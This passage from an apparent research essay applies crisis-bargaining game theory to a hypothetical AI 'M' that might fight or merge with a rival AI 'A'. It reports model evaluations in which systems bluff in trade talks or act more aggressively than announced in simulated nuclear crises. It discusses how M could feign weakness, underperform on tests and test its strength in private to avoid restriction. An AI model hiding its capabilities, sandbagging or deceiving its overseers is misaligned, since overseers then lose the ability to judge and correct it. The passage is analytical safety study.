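Conflict is most likely when the cost of the test is moderate, even though M tests itself less often than when the cost is low. At a cost of 0.03, A would offer 0.40 if it were sure that M had tested itself, but then the test wouldn't be worth its cost to M. If A were sure that M had not tested itself, it would offer 0.35, and the test would be worthwhile. The only stable outcome is that M tests itself some of the time and A offers an amount between 0.35 and 0.40. As the cost rises further, M tests itself less often, so A offers less. The lower offers cause more fights than the reduction in testing prevents.

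A second danger arises when the range of possible strengths is wide compared with the losses from conflict. If M's chance of winning could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8, A would offer only 0.40 to an M that had tested itself, because an offer high enough for the strongest types to accept would give away too much. An untested M expects 0.45 from fighting and would refuse. When testing takes a moderate amount of resources, A sometimes makes the lower offer to an M that turns out to be untested, which starts a fight that a slightly higher offer would have prevented.

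Which row of the table applies to an AI depends on how much it must give up to run a test. Running trials on copies of its own software takes computing power and time. Rehearsing an attack on real infrastructure might also alert A, which could be a much greater loss. Still, 0.0375 is nearly 4 percent of everything in dispute. If the stake were control of the future, few tests would require giving up that much, and M would probably test itself.

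This also matters if A tries to stop M from testing itself, for instance by limiting M's access to computing power. Making the tests slightly harder to run could raise the probability of conflict from 33 percent to as much as 43 percent. The probability would fall to zero only if the tests became so hard to run that M stopped testing altogether.

A might do better by making its offer before M decides whether to test. Gibilisco and colleagues suggest that a proposer in this position would sometimes offer enough that the other side accepts without investigating. In the example, if testing would reduce M's payoff by 0.03, an offer of about 0.37 would be enough. But this works only if A knows that M has not already run the test, which would be hard for A to verify if M can experiment in private.

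The exact percentages depend on the model's assumptions that every strength in the range is equally likely, that one test reveals everything, and that only one side can learn. In reality, both A and M could test themselves, and A's offer might then reveal some of what A had learned.

### How finality affects the offers

In the merger described so far, M can't ask for a better offer before deciding whether to fight, and neither side can renegotiate after the merger. These restrictions affect A and M differently.

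Allowing further offers could prevent some fights. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, studied a model in which two states take turns making offers and either can attack at any time. If the state that wants a better deal cares little about the future, a low offer leads to war, much as it does with a single offer. If that state is patient enough, there are also equilibria in which it answers a low offer with a counteroffer and they settle peacefully. They cite the Agadir crisis of 1911, when Germany first demanded the entire French Congo and eventually accepted considerably less without a war.

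The result may not carry over to A and M, because they don't share an estimate of p. Leventoğlu and Tarar assumed that only costs were hidden. Both states knew p, so dividing the stake in proportion to strength was an obvious settlement.

One side may also be impatient. Leventoğlu and Tarar note that a state might want to strike quickly if its rival is mobilising or finding new allies during the talks. An AI that expected its rival to improve within weeks would have a similar reason to hurry, even if its goals lay centuries ahead.

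The permanence of the merger itself makes A bolder, at least if A cares only about its average payoff. Imagine instead an agreement that divides only a fraction t of the stake now and leaves the rest until M's strength has come to light. If A makes the safe offer and M turns out to be weak, A has overpaid only on the first part. The reward for gambling therefore falls from D to tD, while a fight would still cost C. A gambles when

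q < tD / (tD + C).

If half the stake is left for later, A gambles only when q is below 0.43. A merger settles the whole stake at once (t = 1), so the threshold returns to 0.6. A takes more risk in a merger because it can never recover what it concedes unnecessarily.

This calculation assumes that M's strength would become known and that M could not use its first share to become stronger. It also assumes that A is risk-neutral, so it values a gamble at its average payoff. If A is risk-averse, it can be more cautious when everything depends on one offer. Suppose A values a share by its square root, so that the first quarter of the stake is worth as much to it as the other three quarters combined, and fighting still lowers its payoff by 0.1 on that scale. A then gambles only when q is below about 0.32. People who would lose everything if M won might well have preferences like these, and they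 could not count on later bargains to make up for one bad result.

M simply compares a final offer with its conflict payoff, and a strong M refuses 0.2 whether or not the merger is permanent. Risk aversion would make M more willing to accept a modest share, since fighting could leave it with nothing.

If the sides can keep talking, however, a permanent deal gives both a reason to hold out for better terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, modelled two states choosing between two agreements, each preferring a different one. Both lose something while they disagree, and the first to give in accepts the other's preferred terms. The longer the agreement will last, the more each state gains by getting its way, and the longer both hold out.

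In one version of the model, neither state knows how much the other loses by going without a deal. The expected delay is then roughly 1 divided by the rate at which the states discount the future, or about ten years at 10 percent a year and about a hundred years at 1 percent. Fearon also found that states have no reason to bargain seriously over an agreement they don't expect to last. A successor that both sides trusted would remove that doubt, which would give each side a reason to hold out for even a slightly larger share of the merger weight.

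Such long delays depend on having only two possible agreements. A and M could propose any share between 0 and 1, and Fearon acknowledged that bargaining theory gives no clear prediction in that case. In some models with hidden information, the sides agree almost immediately, while in others the stronger types still wait to show that they need better terms. For A and M, waiting would be especially risky if their relative strength were changing, because the side falling behind might attack before the talks ended.

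## Bluffing, feigning weakness and silence

When A makes the offer, it has to guess M's type. If M makes the demand, A may learn something from the amount, because a strong M can justify asking for more. But a weak M can also make a large demand, so A has to decide how far to trust it.

### How often A must refuse

Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, analysed a bargain in which the side that knows its own strength makes a single demand, and the other side either accepts it or fights.

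In the numerical example, A will concede up to 0.4 to an M it believes is weak and up to 0.7 to an M it believes is strong. A weak M can safely ask for 0.4, because that leaves A with 0.6, and A can't expect more than that from fighting either type.

If A always accepted a demand for 0.7, every weak M would make that demand, and A would learn nothing from it. With q at 0.5, A would expect 0.45 from fighting and get only 0.3 by accepting, so it would do better to refuse. But A can't sensibly refuse every large demand either, because only a strong M would then make one, and if it asked for slightly less than 0.7, A would prefer accepting to fighting.

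The solution is for A to refuse some of the time. Let r be the probability that A refuses a demand for 0.7. A weak M that bluffs gets 0.7 if A accepts and its conflict payoff of 0.2 if A refuses, so on average it gets

0.7 × (1 − r) + 0.2 × r = 0.7 − 0.5r.

Bluffing stops being profitable when this equals the 0.4 that a weak M can get safely. That happens at r = 0.6, so A must refuse three in five large demands to deter bluffing.

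A strong M still makes the demand. It gets 0.5 if A refuses, so it averages 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.58, compared with 0.4 for the modest demand. A gets 0.3 from a strong M whether it accepts or refuses, so it loses nothing by refusing.

No weak M bluffs in this equilibrium, but every fight happens because a weak M could bluff. If A could see M's type, a strong M would receive 0.7. Because A can't, an honest strong M gets only 0.58, a loss of 0.12.

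In general, the refusal rate is D / (D + C), where D is the gap between the two types' chances of winning and C is the total cost of conflict. When A makes the offer itself, it gambles if q is below this same value.

| | Refusal rate | Strong M's payoff if A can see its type | Strong M's payoff if A can't | Strong M's conflict payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical example | 60% | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
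| Strong M wins with probability 0.8 | 71% | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Each side loses 0.2 by fighting | 43% | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Each side loses 0.01 by fighting | 94% | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The last row is the most worrying for a merger over the whole future. A must refuse almost every large demand, and a strong M gains almost nothing by negotiating.

The risk of conflict also depends on which side makes the proposal. When M makes the demand, the probability of a fight is 0.6q. If q is 0.5, that is 30 percent, compared with 50 percent when A makes the offer. If q is 0.8, a demand from M leads to a fight 48 percent of the time, whereas A would make an offer that both types accept.

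This bargain has other equilibria. With q at 0.5, for example, both types could ask for 0.55. Accepting would give A 0.45, the same as it expects from a fight, so it could always accept and there would be no conflict. This works only if A doesn't see a larger demand as a sign of strength, but A has good reason to see it that way. A refusal leaves a strong M with 0.5 and a weak M with 0.2, so a strong M risks less by asking for more. Slantchev's model includes this inference, so the more the informed side demands, the stronger the other side believes it to be.

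In other equilibria, some weak Ms bluff. If q is 0.5, for example, every strong M and half of the weak ones might ask for 0.6, and A would refuse half of those demands. The probability of a fight would then be 37.5 percent. Slantchev considers these equilibria less plausible because they require A to refuse every larger demand, which stops a strong M from distinguishing itself by asking for more.

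### Why plain statements carry no information

M could also tell A that it is strong. Fearon studied a version of his model in which one state can announce what it would fight for before the other decides how much to take. Economists call such an announcement cheap talk if it has no direct effect on either state's payoffs. In that case, unless the second state chooses at random among its demands, it makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war stays the same. This is because every type of the first state would make any announcement that led to better terms.

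The same reasoning applies when A makes the offer. If M could raise that offer from 0.2 to 0.5 by saying "I am strong", a weak M would gain 0.3 by saying so.

Cheap talk can work under other conditions. Fearon notes that states that deal with each other repeatedly may protect a reputation for telling the truth. M has less reason to protect such a reputation, because after a merger A will have no later negotiation in which to punish a lie.

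Another exception is bargaining over more than one issue. Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, showed that states bargaining over two issues can send costless signals about their resolve that greatly change what the other side believes. Sometimes a state can convey with certainty that it will fight unless it gets its way on both. A merger that settles a single weight has only one issue, but if A and M negotiated separate shares of, say, computing power and territory, their statements might carry more information. However, Trager's result is about willingness to fight, and it may not extend to M's hidden strength, which also changes what A would get from a fight.

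### What makes a signal credible

Fearon argues that a signal is informative only if sending it has drawbacks that might deter a less capable or less determined state. States send such signals by building weapons, mobilising troops, stationing forces abroad, signing alliances or making public threats that would embarrass them if they backed down. Some of these actions have immediate drawbacks, while others hurt the state mainly if it later retreats.

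Giving up resources in advance is not enough by itself. Suppose M publicly destroys some of its own resources to prove that it is strong, and A then accepts a demand for 0.7. To deter a weak M, which would otherwise get 0.4, from doing the same, the loss must be at least 0.3. But a strong M would then keep at most 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 it expects from fighting.

A useful signal must therefore reduce a weak M's payoff more than a strong M's. If a demonstration reduced a weak M's payoff by at least 0.3 and a strong M's by less than 0.12, A could accept the large demand every time, and a strong M would do better than it does when A refuses 60 percent of the time. For an AI, the demonstration might be an engineering or codebreaking task that a strong system could do easily and a weak one only with enormous computing power. If a weak system could not do it at all, the demonstration would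 be unfakeable proof of strength rather than a costly signal.

The risk of conflict is also worse for a weak M that bluffs than for a strong M. A refusal leaves the weak M with 0.2 instead of 0.7, a loss of 0.5, while the strong M loses only 0.2. Fearon concludes that a rational state may knowingly run a real risk of war to show that it will fight. Costly signals therefore don't reliably prevent conflict and can make it more likely.

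Acquiring more hardware is different because it makes M stronger as well as costing money. In earlier work on military mobilisation, Slantchev found that the expense discourages bluffing, while the added strength makes the opponent more willing to concede. A strong state can therefore get better terms without a higher risk. M could do something similar by building data centres where A can see them, provided A doesn't attack before they are finished.

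Costs that M would bear only if it backed down matter because of an assumption in the refusal calculation, which is that M always fights when A refuses. If a weak M could withdraw its demand and ask for 0.4 instead, a failed bluff would cost it nothing. It would gain from bluffing unless A refused every time. Now suppose that backing down costs M an amount b. The refusal rate that makes bluffing unprofitable is

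r = 0.3 / (0.3 + b).

A must refuse 75 percent of large demands if b is 0.1, but only 60 percent if b is 0.2, because a weak M then does no better by backing down than by fighting. A strong M is therefore better off when backing down is known to bring a large loss, even though it never intends to back down.

M has no voters who might punish it for backing down, as an elected leader does. If a suitable third party existed, M could deposit resources with it, to be destroyed if M retreated. M could also hand the decision to a program that A can read. Game theorists have shown that programs which read each other's code can reach deals that ordinary players cannot. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is difficult with current AI because a neural network consists of numbers that another system cannot usefully read. In the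 paper's experiments, language models instead wrote strategies as ordinary source code, which other language models could interpret. The method worked in simple coordination games and a small simulated world in which agents gather food together.

M would still have to show that the readable program, and not some other part of M, controls its forces. Even then, the program would prove only that M will fight if A refuses. A weak M could install the same program, and if A believed M was weak, A would rather fight for 0.6 than accept 0.3.

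### The incentive to look weak

So far, M's chance of winning has not depended on what A believes. In practice it might, because A can prepare if it expects a strong opponent. M then has a reason to hide its strength as well as to advertise it.

Slantchev's main example is the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, the US government had to decide whether its forces should continue into North Korea, and concluded that China was very unlikely to intervene. China had made few visible preparations, but it secretly moved more than 300,000 troops into North Korea, under orders to hide by day and stand still if an aircraft appeared. In late November, US commanders estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese troops were there. General Douglas MacArthur launched an offensive on 24 November, and a huge Chinese counterattack defeated it.

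A visible deployment might have persuaded the Americans to stop, but it would also have exposed Chinese troops to much stronger air power and given the United States time to prepare. Slantchev argues that China accepted a smaller chance of deterring the Americans in return for surprise if deterrence failed. He allows that war may already have been unavoidable by November. Fearon describes a similar problem for Japan in 1904, when explaining how it planned to beat Russia might have ruined the plan.

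In Slantchev's model, the side that refuses a demand can use extra resources to prepare before the fight. To add this to the numerical example, suppose a strong M wins with probability 0.6 if A has prepared and 0.8 if A has not, while a weak M wins with probability 0.3 either way. Preparing uses resources worth 0.1 to A, so it is worth doing only if A thinks M is at least 50 percent likely to be strong.

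| M's demand | Which types make it | What A does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | Every weak M and some strong ones | Accepts |
| 0.80 | Only strong Ms | Refuses half the time, then prepares and fights |

A strong M that asks for 0.80 gets it half the time and otherwise gets 0.5 from fighting a prepared A. Its average is 0.65, the same as it would get by pretending to be weak. If q is 0.6, a strong M feigns weakness two times out of three. A weak M also benefits, because A suspects that it might be strong. It gets 0.65, whereas A would concede only 0.4 if it knew that M was weak.

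Feigning weakness is more dangerous when both sides lose little by fighting. If each side lost only 0.01, the moderate demand would fall to 0.56, while a strong M would expect 0.79 from fighting an unprepared A. M would then ask for 0.56, hoping that A refused. Slantchev calls this luring the opponent into war. This result appears less robust than his others, because it disappeared in a more detailed version of the model where both sides choose how hard to fight. He suspects that the particular formula he used for the chance of winning made it disappear.

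Slantchev finds that a strong side feigns weakness less often when it would gain more by catching its opponent unprepared. An opponent with that much to lose prepares on slight suspicion, so the deception rarely works. A could use this by making preparation easier, for example by planning in advance how to isolate its critical systems. M would then have less reason to hide its strength, although in Slantchev's model easier preparation also makes A less willing to concede, which makes luring A more attractive to M.

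An AI's incentives are likely to reverse when talks begin. Beforehand, M wants to seem harmless so that A doesn't restrict its computing power or repair the flaws it hopes to exploit. Once the two are negotiating shares, M wants to seem strong. Suppose M has done badly on every test A has run, then claims at the start of talks that it would win a fight with probability 0.6. Either it underperformed deliberately or it is bluffing now. A strong M and a weak M would both produce these results and make this claim, so A is left with roughly the estimate it started with. Researchers have found that some models will deliberately underperform on tests.

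Silence is also hard to interpret. M might send no costly signal because it has no strength to show, or because it is saving its strength for a surprise. Slantchev concludes that it isn't safe to infer weakness from the absence of a signal. Successful deception can also mislead the deceiver. If M convinces A that it is weak and A then behaves boldly, M will attribute A's boldness to the deception, even if A has real strengths that M doesn't know about.

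### Whether honesty is a handicap

A might be unable to bluff. Developers try to train AI systems to be honest, and an aligned system might refuse to lie even to an enemy. To see how much A would lose by being honest, suppose A's strength is hidden and the numbers are the same as before, so that A wins with probability 0.3 if weak and 0.6 if strong. The table compares an A that M knows to be truthful with an A whose claims M has no reason to believe.

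| | Strong A gets | Weak A gets |
|---|---|---|
| A makes the demand, and M believes it | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| A makes the demand, and M can't trust it | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| M makes the offer, and believes A | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| M makes the offer, can't trust A, and thinks A is at least 60% likely to be strong | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Honesty is an advantage when A makes the demand. A strong A can state its strength, and M accepts without a fight. A weak A loses nothing by being honest, because M's refusal rate already made bluffing unprofitable. The exception is an equilibrium where M's uncertainty about A's strength benefits a weak A, such as the one in which both types ask for 0.55.

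When M makes the offer, honesty can lower A's payoff, because M offers a truthful A only its conflict payoff. For a weak A this is 0.2, whereas it would receive 0.5 if M couldn't trust it and thought it was probably strong. An honest A should therefore try to make the offer itself.

All this assumes that M knows A is honest. A can't establish this by saying so, since a dishonest A would say the same. M would need other evidence, such as a record of A admitting things that damaged its own position, or access to A's training and internal workings. Even from an honest A, M learns only what A's AI believes. If the people in charge gave that AI false information about its own forces, it could mislead M without lying.

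Slantchev argues that a believable threat also warns the other side to prepare, which gives a reason to doubt that openness helps. This is his reply to the many political scientists who think democracies have an advantage in crises because public debate makes it hard for their leaders to bluff, and so makes their threats believable. In his model, leaders who can't hide their resolve get worse terms when they are unwilling to fight, and run a greater risk of war when they are willing. But these leaders still have to prove their resolve by making risky demands. If M trusted A's word completely, A would not have to do this.

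An honest A would still have to be careful about what it disclosed. Telling M that A has a 0.6 chance of winning could improve A's terms, but explaining which defences A relies on could lower that chance. A could decline to answer some questions without lying.

### What happens when language models bargain

Several recent experiments have tested how language models behave when they bargain with private information. In most of them, a failed negotiation means only that no trade takes place, so the experiments provide better evidence about bluffing and disclosure than about the threat of conflict.

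In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models negotiated over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each buyer had a maximum price and each seller a minimum, and a profitable deal was always possible. In some trials, one side knew both limits and the other knew only the range its opponent's limit came from. There were 80 trials in each condition. Another model rated the informed side's honesty from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for full openness against its own interest. The informed sides averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 meant "misleading but technically true".

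The misleading claims brought no advantage. With all five models, the uninformed side got more of the gains, although bargaining theory predicts that the informed side will capture most of them. When the seller was informed, the buyer received about 70 percent of the gains with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 59 percent with GPT-5.5. Uninformed models based their opening offers on the limit they expected the other side to have, and in about two thirds of trials those offers went beyond its true limit. Informed models made more moderate opening offers and conceded more. If M bargains like these models, its private information might therefore be worth less than the theory implies.

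There is little reason to expect honesty from a system trained to win. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profits, it got better deals but became less honest. When they trained buyers and sellers together, the sellers became aggressive, the two sides did not settle into cooperation, and they gained less in total than the untrained models had.

Firmness can help both sides, however. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, each of which knew only its own limit. The most successful model opened with extreme demands and then made measured concessions, winning the largest share of the gains and completing the most deals. Buyers that conceded quickly did worst on both measures. This is consistent with the case for caution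 in a merger, because these models could make many offers and lost only the trade if they misjudged. An M whose first extreme demand might start a fight has no such room to adjust.

A bluff may have ruined a deal in one negotiation from *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026). The seller, Claude Sonnet 5, had a cost of 22.4, and the buyer, GPT-5.1, valued the item at 26.6. When the buyer offered 25, the seller noted in its private reasoning that this would be profitable, but told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. The buyer then reasoned that the seller's cost was probably above 25. The seller also refused the buyer's last offer of 26, so both got nothing. A single transcript can't show how common this is, or that the false claim caused the failure.

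In their main experiment, Erdogan and colleagues tested whether revealing private information improves results. Ten models bargained in pairs under three conditions. In the first, each agent knew only its own limit. In the second, it also knew whether a profitable deal existed, and in the third, it knew both limits. They used 15 combinations of cost and value, let either side start, and scored each result from 0 for no deal to 1 for an equal split.

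Exact information often produced more deals but less equal ones. In negotiations of up to four messages, GPT-5.1 agents reached agreement 70 percent of the time when told only that a deal was possible, and 93 percent of the time when told both limits. The average score of their deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24. With six messages, exact information improved the overall score for seven of the ten models and lowered it for three.

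The effect of exact information also depended on the size of the possible gains. The researchers tested all six pairings of four of the models. When the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's value was small, exact information raised every pair's average score by 8 to 78 points out of 100. When the gap was large, the three pairs that included GPT-5.1 did worse with exact information. A merger in which fighting would destroy only a small fraction of the stake has a similarly narrow range of acceptable deals, so it resembles the cases in which disclosure helped most. But the experimenters guaranteed that the disclosed information was true, and M and A would have no such guarantee.

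Erdogan and colleagues cite laboratory experiments by Alvin Roth, Michael Malouf and Keith Murnighan, which also found that disclosure changes how people divide gains and that it matters who receives the information. Those subjects were not bargaining under threat of conflict either. If they failed to agree, they lost the prize, but nobody attacked them.

### Reputation in simulated crises

Simulated crises come closer to the choice between a deal and a fight. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, every model announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could differ. Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low. Once a crisis reached the nuclear level, most of its actions were more aggressive than its announcements, which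 were more misleading because it had been reliable earlier.

GPT-5.2 came closest to feigning weakness. In games without a deadline it was usually restrained, its rivals learned that they could safely escalate, and it lost every game. In games with a deadline it won 75 percent of the time. In one, it appeared passive for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear strike, which a random accident built into the game turned into all-out nuclear war. Its opponent, Gemini 3 Flash, had just cited GPT-5.2's history of backing down as a reason to expect a conventional attack. The earlier restraint may not have been a plan, since GPT-5.2 was also restrained in games where this only made it lose, but Gemini would have seen the same behavior either way.

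The games also suggest that a reputation for honesty is not enough to protect an aligned side. GPT-5.2's rivals often rated it highly credible, and in the games without deadlines they believed it would hold back. Credibility helps A only if M believes that A would fight rather than accept a bad deal.

No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. If M behaved this way, it would fight after a refusal even if it had been bluffing, which is the assumption behind the 60 percent refusal rate. But the games rewarded territorial gains and victory, and gave the leaders no way to merge their countries. The models may also have played more recklessly than they would with real weapons.

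The experiments are more useful for ruling out assumptions about far stronger systems than for predicting their behaviour. They show that a capable model does not automatically bargain honestly, exploit what it knows, or reach a fair deal once both sides know the facts. The models also differed too much from one another for any of them to represent M. A stronger system might come closer to the equilibrium in which weak types don't bluff because they expect A to refuse, or it might find ways to bluff convincingly that current models do not attempt.

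If one system became strong enough, bluffing would stop mattering. Goldstein argues that strategic models of conflict no longer apply when one side is vastly stronger, as when people step on anthills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. An M that was certain to win without losses would have a conflict payoff of 1, so it would refuse any merger that gave A a share and would have no reason to exaggerate its strength.

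## When no bargaining procedure can guarantee a deal

So far, either A has made a single offer or M has made a single demand, and both procedures sometimes ended in a fight. A different procedure, such as several rounds of offers or talks through a neutral party, might have prevented those fights. Or some fights might be unavoidable under any procedure as long as M knows its type and A does not. We can find out using mechanism design, a branch of economics that studies what different rules can achieve among parties with private information.

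### Ruling out every procedure at once

There are too many possible procedures to examine one by one, but the revelation principle, associated with the economist Roger Myerson, makes this unnecessary. Under this principle, any equilibrium outcome of any procedure can also be reached by a much simpler one, in which each side reports its type in confidence to a neutral party. The neutral party then applies a rule that both sides know, and under which neither side gains by lying.

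Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, explain why a neutral party can reproduce the outcome of a bargaining procedure without giving either side a reason to lie. The neutral party takes each side's report of its type, works out what a side of that type would have done in the original procedure, and carries out the result. If a side could gain by lying to the neutral party, it could also have gained in the original procedure by behaving like a different type, so the original behaviour would not have been an equilibrium.

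In one equilibrium, a weak M demands 0.4, a strong M demands 0.7, and A refuses 60 percent of demands for 0.7. In the equivalent reporting procedure, an M that reports weakness receives 0.4, while an M that reports strength receives 0.7 with probability 0.4 and otherwise has to fight. A weak M averages 0.4 whichever report it makes, and a strong M does best by telling the truth. Fights are as frequent as before because, with fewer of them, a weak M would gain by claiming to be strong.

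The principle is useful mainly for proving impossibility results. If no honest reporting procedure always prevents conflict, then no procedure does, however many offers, counteroffers and messages it allows.

Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, applied this reasoning to disputes between states. They required agreements to be voluntary, meaning that either side can consider what the terms reveal about its opponent before deciding whether to accept them or fight.

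Suppose some procedure always kept the peace between A and M. M's payoff would then equal its share, and its strength would affect that share only through what M said or did. If acting strong brought a larger share on average, a weak M would act strong too, since there would be no risk of conflict to deter it. Every type of M would therefore have to receive the same average share. Fey and Ramsay conclude that strong types can do better than weak ones only if there is some chance of war.

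### Hidden costs and hidden strength

When both sides know p and only the costs of conflict are hidden, Fey and Ramsay show that some procedure always avoids conflict. An arbitrator could propose that M receive p and A receive 1 − p. Each side would get what it would win on average in a fight without the costs of fighting, so both would agree whatever those costs were. If each side's cost could be anything from zero upwards, every procedure that always avoids conflict must give the sides these same shares on average.

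Fey and Ramsay's example of hidden resolve is Britain's view of Germany in the 1930s. The British Foreign Office knew a fair amount about German armaments but was unsure how far Hitler would go. Their example of hidden strength is the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself, but they did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

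The two kinds of uncertainty can look identical from M's side. In the table, M's conflict payoff is either 0.2 or 0.5 in both cases.

| What A does not know | Possible case | p | M's cost of conflict | M's conflict payoff | A's conflict payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M's cost | High cost | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| M's cost | Low cost | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| M's strength | Weak | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
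| M's strength | Strong | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

M's strength also affects what A would get from fighting, but M's cost does not. Both sides would therefore always accept a share of 0.6 when only M's cost is hidden, but when M's strength is hidden, A would refuse it if it thought M was probably weak.

Fey and Ramsay turn this into a condition on the losses from fighting. Let P_M be the chance of winning that the strongest type of M expects, averaged over everything A might be, and let P_A be the same for the strongest type of A. With C again the two sides' total cost of conflict, some procedure can guarantee peace only if

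C ≥ P_M + P_A − 1.

The right-hand side is the amount by which the two most confident types' combined expectations exceed the whole stake. If fighting would destroy at least that much, a fixed split can satisfy both of them, and therefore every weaker type. If it would destroy less, no procedure with voluntary agreements can always prevent a fight.

### When the procedure is to blame

In the numerical example, a procedure that always keeps the peace must give M the same average share whether it is weak or strong. A strong M needs at least 0.5. A puts p at 0.3 + 0.3q on average, so it expects 0.6 − 0.3q from fighting and can concede at most 0.4 + 0.3q. Both conditions hold only if

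0.4 + 0.3q ≥ 0.5,

which means that q must be at least 1/3.

If q is below 1/3, no procedure could remove the risk of conflict, so the risk comes from hidden information itself. If q is between 1/3 and 0.6, A still gambles on a low offer, but the risk comes from the procedure. With q at 0.5, for instance, A's offer leads to a fight half the time, while a fixed share between 0.5 and 0.55 would always avoid one.

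In general, a bargaining procedure can guarantee peace only when q is at least 1 − C/D, where D is the difference between the two types' chances of winning.

| | Some procedure guarantees peace if q is at least | A's single offer risks a fight if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical example | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Strong M wins with probability 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Each side loses 0.2 by fighting | 0 | 0.43 |
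| Each side loses 0.01 by fighting | 0.93 | 0.94 |

In the last row, which resembles a dispute over the whole future, changing the procedure could guarantee peace only between 0.93 and 0.94. When each side would lose 0.2, however, every fight results from the choice of procedure.

Peace is hardest to guarantee when M is probably weak. Bester and Wärneryd (2006), in *Conflict and the Social Contract*, found the same pattern in a model where both sides have hidden strength. The more likely one side is to be weak, the more its opponent expects from a fight and the less that opponent will concede. But if the side is in fact strong, the least it will accept stays the same. Bester and Wärneryd connect this with the Roman writer Vegetius, who advised anyone wanting peace to prepare for war.

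The version of the example with many possible strengths gives a more hopeful result. If M's chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, A's best offer leads to a fight a third of the time. A fixed share for M between 0.5 and 0.55 would avoid those fights, because even the strongest M would accept 0.5, and A, which expects 0.45 from fighting, would concede up to 0.55. If the range instead runs from 0.3 to 0.8, the strongest M needs 0.7 but A will concede at most 0.65, so no bargaining procedure can guarantee a deal.

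A peaceful procedure may exist and still not be chosen. Fey and Kenkel show that if only one side has private information, the other can't do better than a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, even if it can design any procedure. So with q at 0.5, A would still choose its gamble over offering a share that a strong M would always accept.

*Bargaining Power in Crisis Bargaining* (Leventoğlu, 2022) examines what happens if the informed side chooses the procedure instead. The model assumes losses large enough for a common share to be acceptable, which in the numerical example means that q is at least 1/3. Under this assumption, the informed side would not choose the equilibrium in which its weak type sometimes bluffs, so bluffing need not cause war when that side controls the rules.

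But a strong M might still prefer to risk a fight. It averages 0.58 by demanding 0.7 and fighting when A refuses. A fixed share can give it at most 0.4 + 0.3q, which is less than 0.58 whenever q is below 0.6. So when q is between 1/3 and 0.6, neither A nor a strong M would choose the peaceful procedure. A weak M would like it, but proposing it might reveal that M is weak. Someone else would probably have to suggest the fixed share, or both sides would have to adopt it before M knew its type.

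This may help explain why ultimatums were not a statistically significant predictor of escalation to war in Fey and Kenkel's data on international crises. They had expected no systematic relationship, because states that choose their bargaining procedures well should face the same risk of war whatever form the talks take.

### When both sides hide their strength

A may have private information too. Suppose each side's strength is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and each side knows only its own. Let t_M and t_A be the two numbers, and let M's chance of winning be

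p = 0.5 + 0.4 × (t_M − t_A).

The strongest M (t_M = 1) doesn't know A's strength, so it uses the average of 0.5 and expects to win with probability 0.7. The strongest A also expects to win with probability 0.7. Together they expect 1.4 before subtracting the losses from fighting, so no procedure can guarantee peace if those losses total less than 0.4.

If each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, the strongest type of each would demand 0.6, and the two demands would add up to 1.2, more than the whole stake. Yet if these two types met and could see each other's strength, they would agree that p was 0.5, and an even split would leave each 0.1 better off than fighting. In *Mechanism design goes to war* (Fey and Ramsay, 2008), the strongest types cause the failure because each is almost certain that it is the stronger side.

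In this example, the losses needed to guarantee peace are twice as large when both sides' strength is hidden as when only M's is. If everyone knew that t_A was 0.5, the strongest M would expect to win with probability 0.7 and A would put its own chance at 0.5, so total losses of 0.2 would be enough.

Fey and Ramsay prove that where guaranteed peace is impossible, it stays impossible even if the procedure tries to discourage bluffing by destroying part of the stake whenever a side claims to be strong. A peaceful procedure still has to satisfy the strongest types, and destroying resources leaves less to offer them.

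### What a mediator can do when peace is not certain

Even when no procedure can remove the risk of conflict, some lead to much less conflict than others. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, compared an arbitrator, who can enforce decisions, with a mediator, who can only make proposals. In their model, where each side may be weak or strong, a mediator who collects confidential reports can keep the peace as often as the best arbitrator.

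Their approach also works in the numerical example, where only M's type is hidden. Suppose q is 0.2, so no procedure is certain to succeed. M reports its type privately to a mediator, which follows these rules:

| M's report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Weak | Proposes 0.5 for M with probability 0.4, and 0.4 with probability 0.6 |
| Strong | Proposes 0.5 for M with probability 0.8, and otherwise ends the talks |

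A weak M averages 0.44 if it tells the truth. If it claims to be strong, it gets 0.5 four times out of five and 0.2 from fighting the rest of the time, which also averages 0.44, so it has no reason to lie. A strong M expects 0.5 either way.

A accepts both proposals. A learns from a proposal of 0.4 that M is weak, and accepting leaves A with 0.6, the same as fighting. A proposal of 0.5 could follow either report, and A then thinks M is strong with probability 1/3. A expects 0.5 from a fight, so it is willing to accept 0.5.

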